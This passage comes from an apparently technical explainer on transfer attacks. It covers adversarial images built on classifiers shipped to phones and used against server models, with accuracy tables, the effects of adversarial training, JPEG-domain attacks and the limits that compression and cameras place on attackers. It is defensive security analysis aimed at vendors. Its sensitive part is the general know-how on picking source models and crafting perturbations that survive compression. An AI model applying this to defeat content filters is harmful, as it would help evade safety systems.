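| Ordinary small networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained small networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |
| Ordinary MobileNetV2 | 40.0% | 49.1% |
| Adversarially trained MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 11.3% |

The largest effect occurs when both models are adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on similar features, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, while ordinary networks rely more on textures that differ between models. They base this on maps of which pixels influenced a few networks, which is weaker evidence than the accuracies.

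For a vendor with an adversarially trained server model, these figures are a warning. Shipping an ordinary phone classifier left the server models at 48.1% accuracy, and shipping an adversarially trained one left them at 13.2%. But the networks were trained against changes of two levels and attacked with changes of sixteen, and a smaller attack might produce a different ranking. An attacker can also download a public robust model and use it as the source, and Awad and colleagues say they will release all of theirs. The shipped model adds most to the attacker's options when its classes are private, as in a company's own content filter, because no public model has the same task.

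If the server model is ordinary, the extra risk is smaller and depends on that model's design. In the three pairs from the same family, such as EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, the ordinary small model was the better source of attacks. Attacks built on the adversarially trained B0 reduced B7's accuracy to 22.9%, while those built on the ordinary B0 reduced it to 14.4%.

If the vendor ships an undefended classifier to protect the server, anyone with the shipped weights can fool that classifier almost at will. The vendor therefore has to decide whether the shipped classifier or the one on the server makes the more important decision. Before release, the vendor can attack its other models with images made on the shipped one. If too many of these attacks succeed, it can change the other models' design or add the images to their training.

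### What restricts real attackers

All these figures assume that the altered input reaches the classifier intact. On phones, victims normally control their own inputs, and Huang and colleagues add that tampering with the inputs or the app is detectable once a product is in use. Even a picture the attacker controls goes through steps such as resizing and normalisation before it reaches the model, and many services also compress pictures.

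These steps can add to the benefit of adversarial training. Suppose compression and resizing halve pixel-level changes. An attacker who needs a change of one level at the classifier's input must then change the picture by two levels, which is still hard to see. If adversarial training raises the required change to eight levels, the attacker must change the picture by sixteen, which may spoil it. This is only an illustration, because real compression does not shrink every change by the same factor.

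An attacker can also plan for compression. One attack that Kaufmann and colleagues tested searches for changes in the compressed form of a JPEG file, where small rounded changes can survive. Under this attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.0% accuracy, one trained on per-pixel changes had 6.9%, and one trained on changes limited in Euclidean length had 39.7%. A Euclidean training budget may therefore be the better choice for a classifier that mostly receives JPEG pictures.

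Cameras restrict attackers more, because an attacker must print and test each version, which keeps k small. The low success rates that Wang and colleagues measured on commercial traffic-sign systems are consistent with this. When no attacker controls the input, as when a user photographs their own skin, the figures for random changes are closer to the actual risk than those for PGD.

The content must also remain useful to the attacker. An advertisement has to attract customers, and an explicit picture has to remain recognisable. Kaufmann and colleagues checked in a human study that their attacks, at the reported strength, left the subject of the picture recognisable, so this requirement alone would not stop those attacks. The requirement is stricter for programs, which must still run. However, an attacker who sends a file can deliver every byte exactly as tested, without a camera or compression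 in between.
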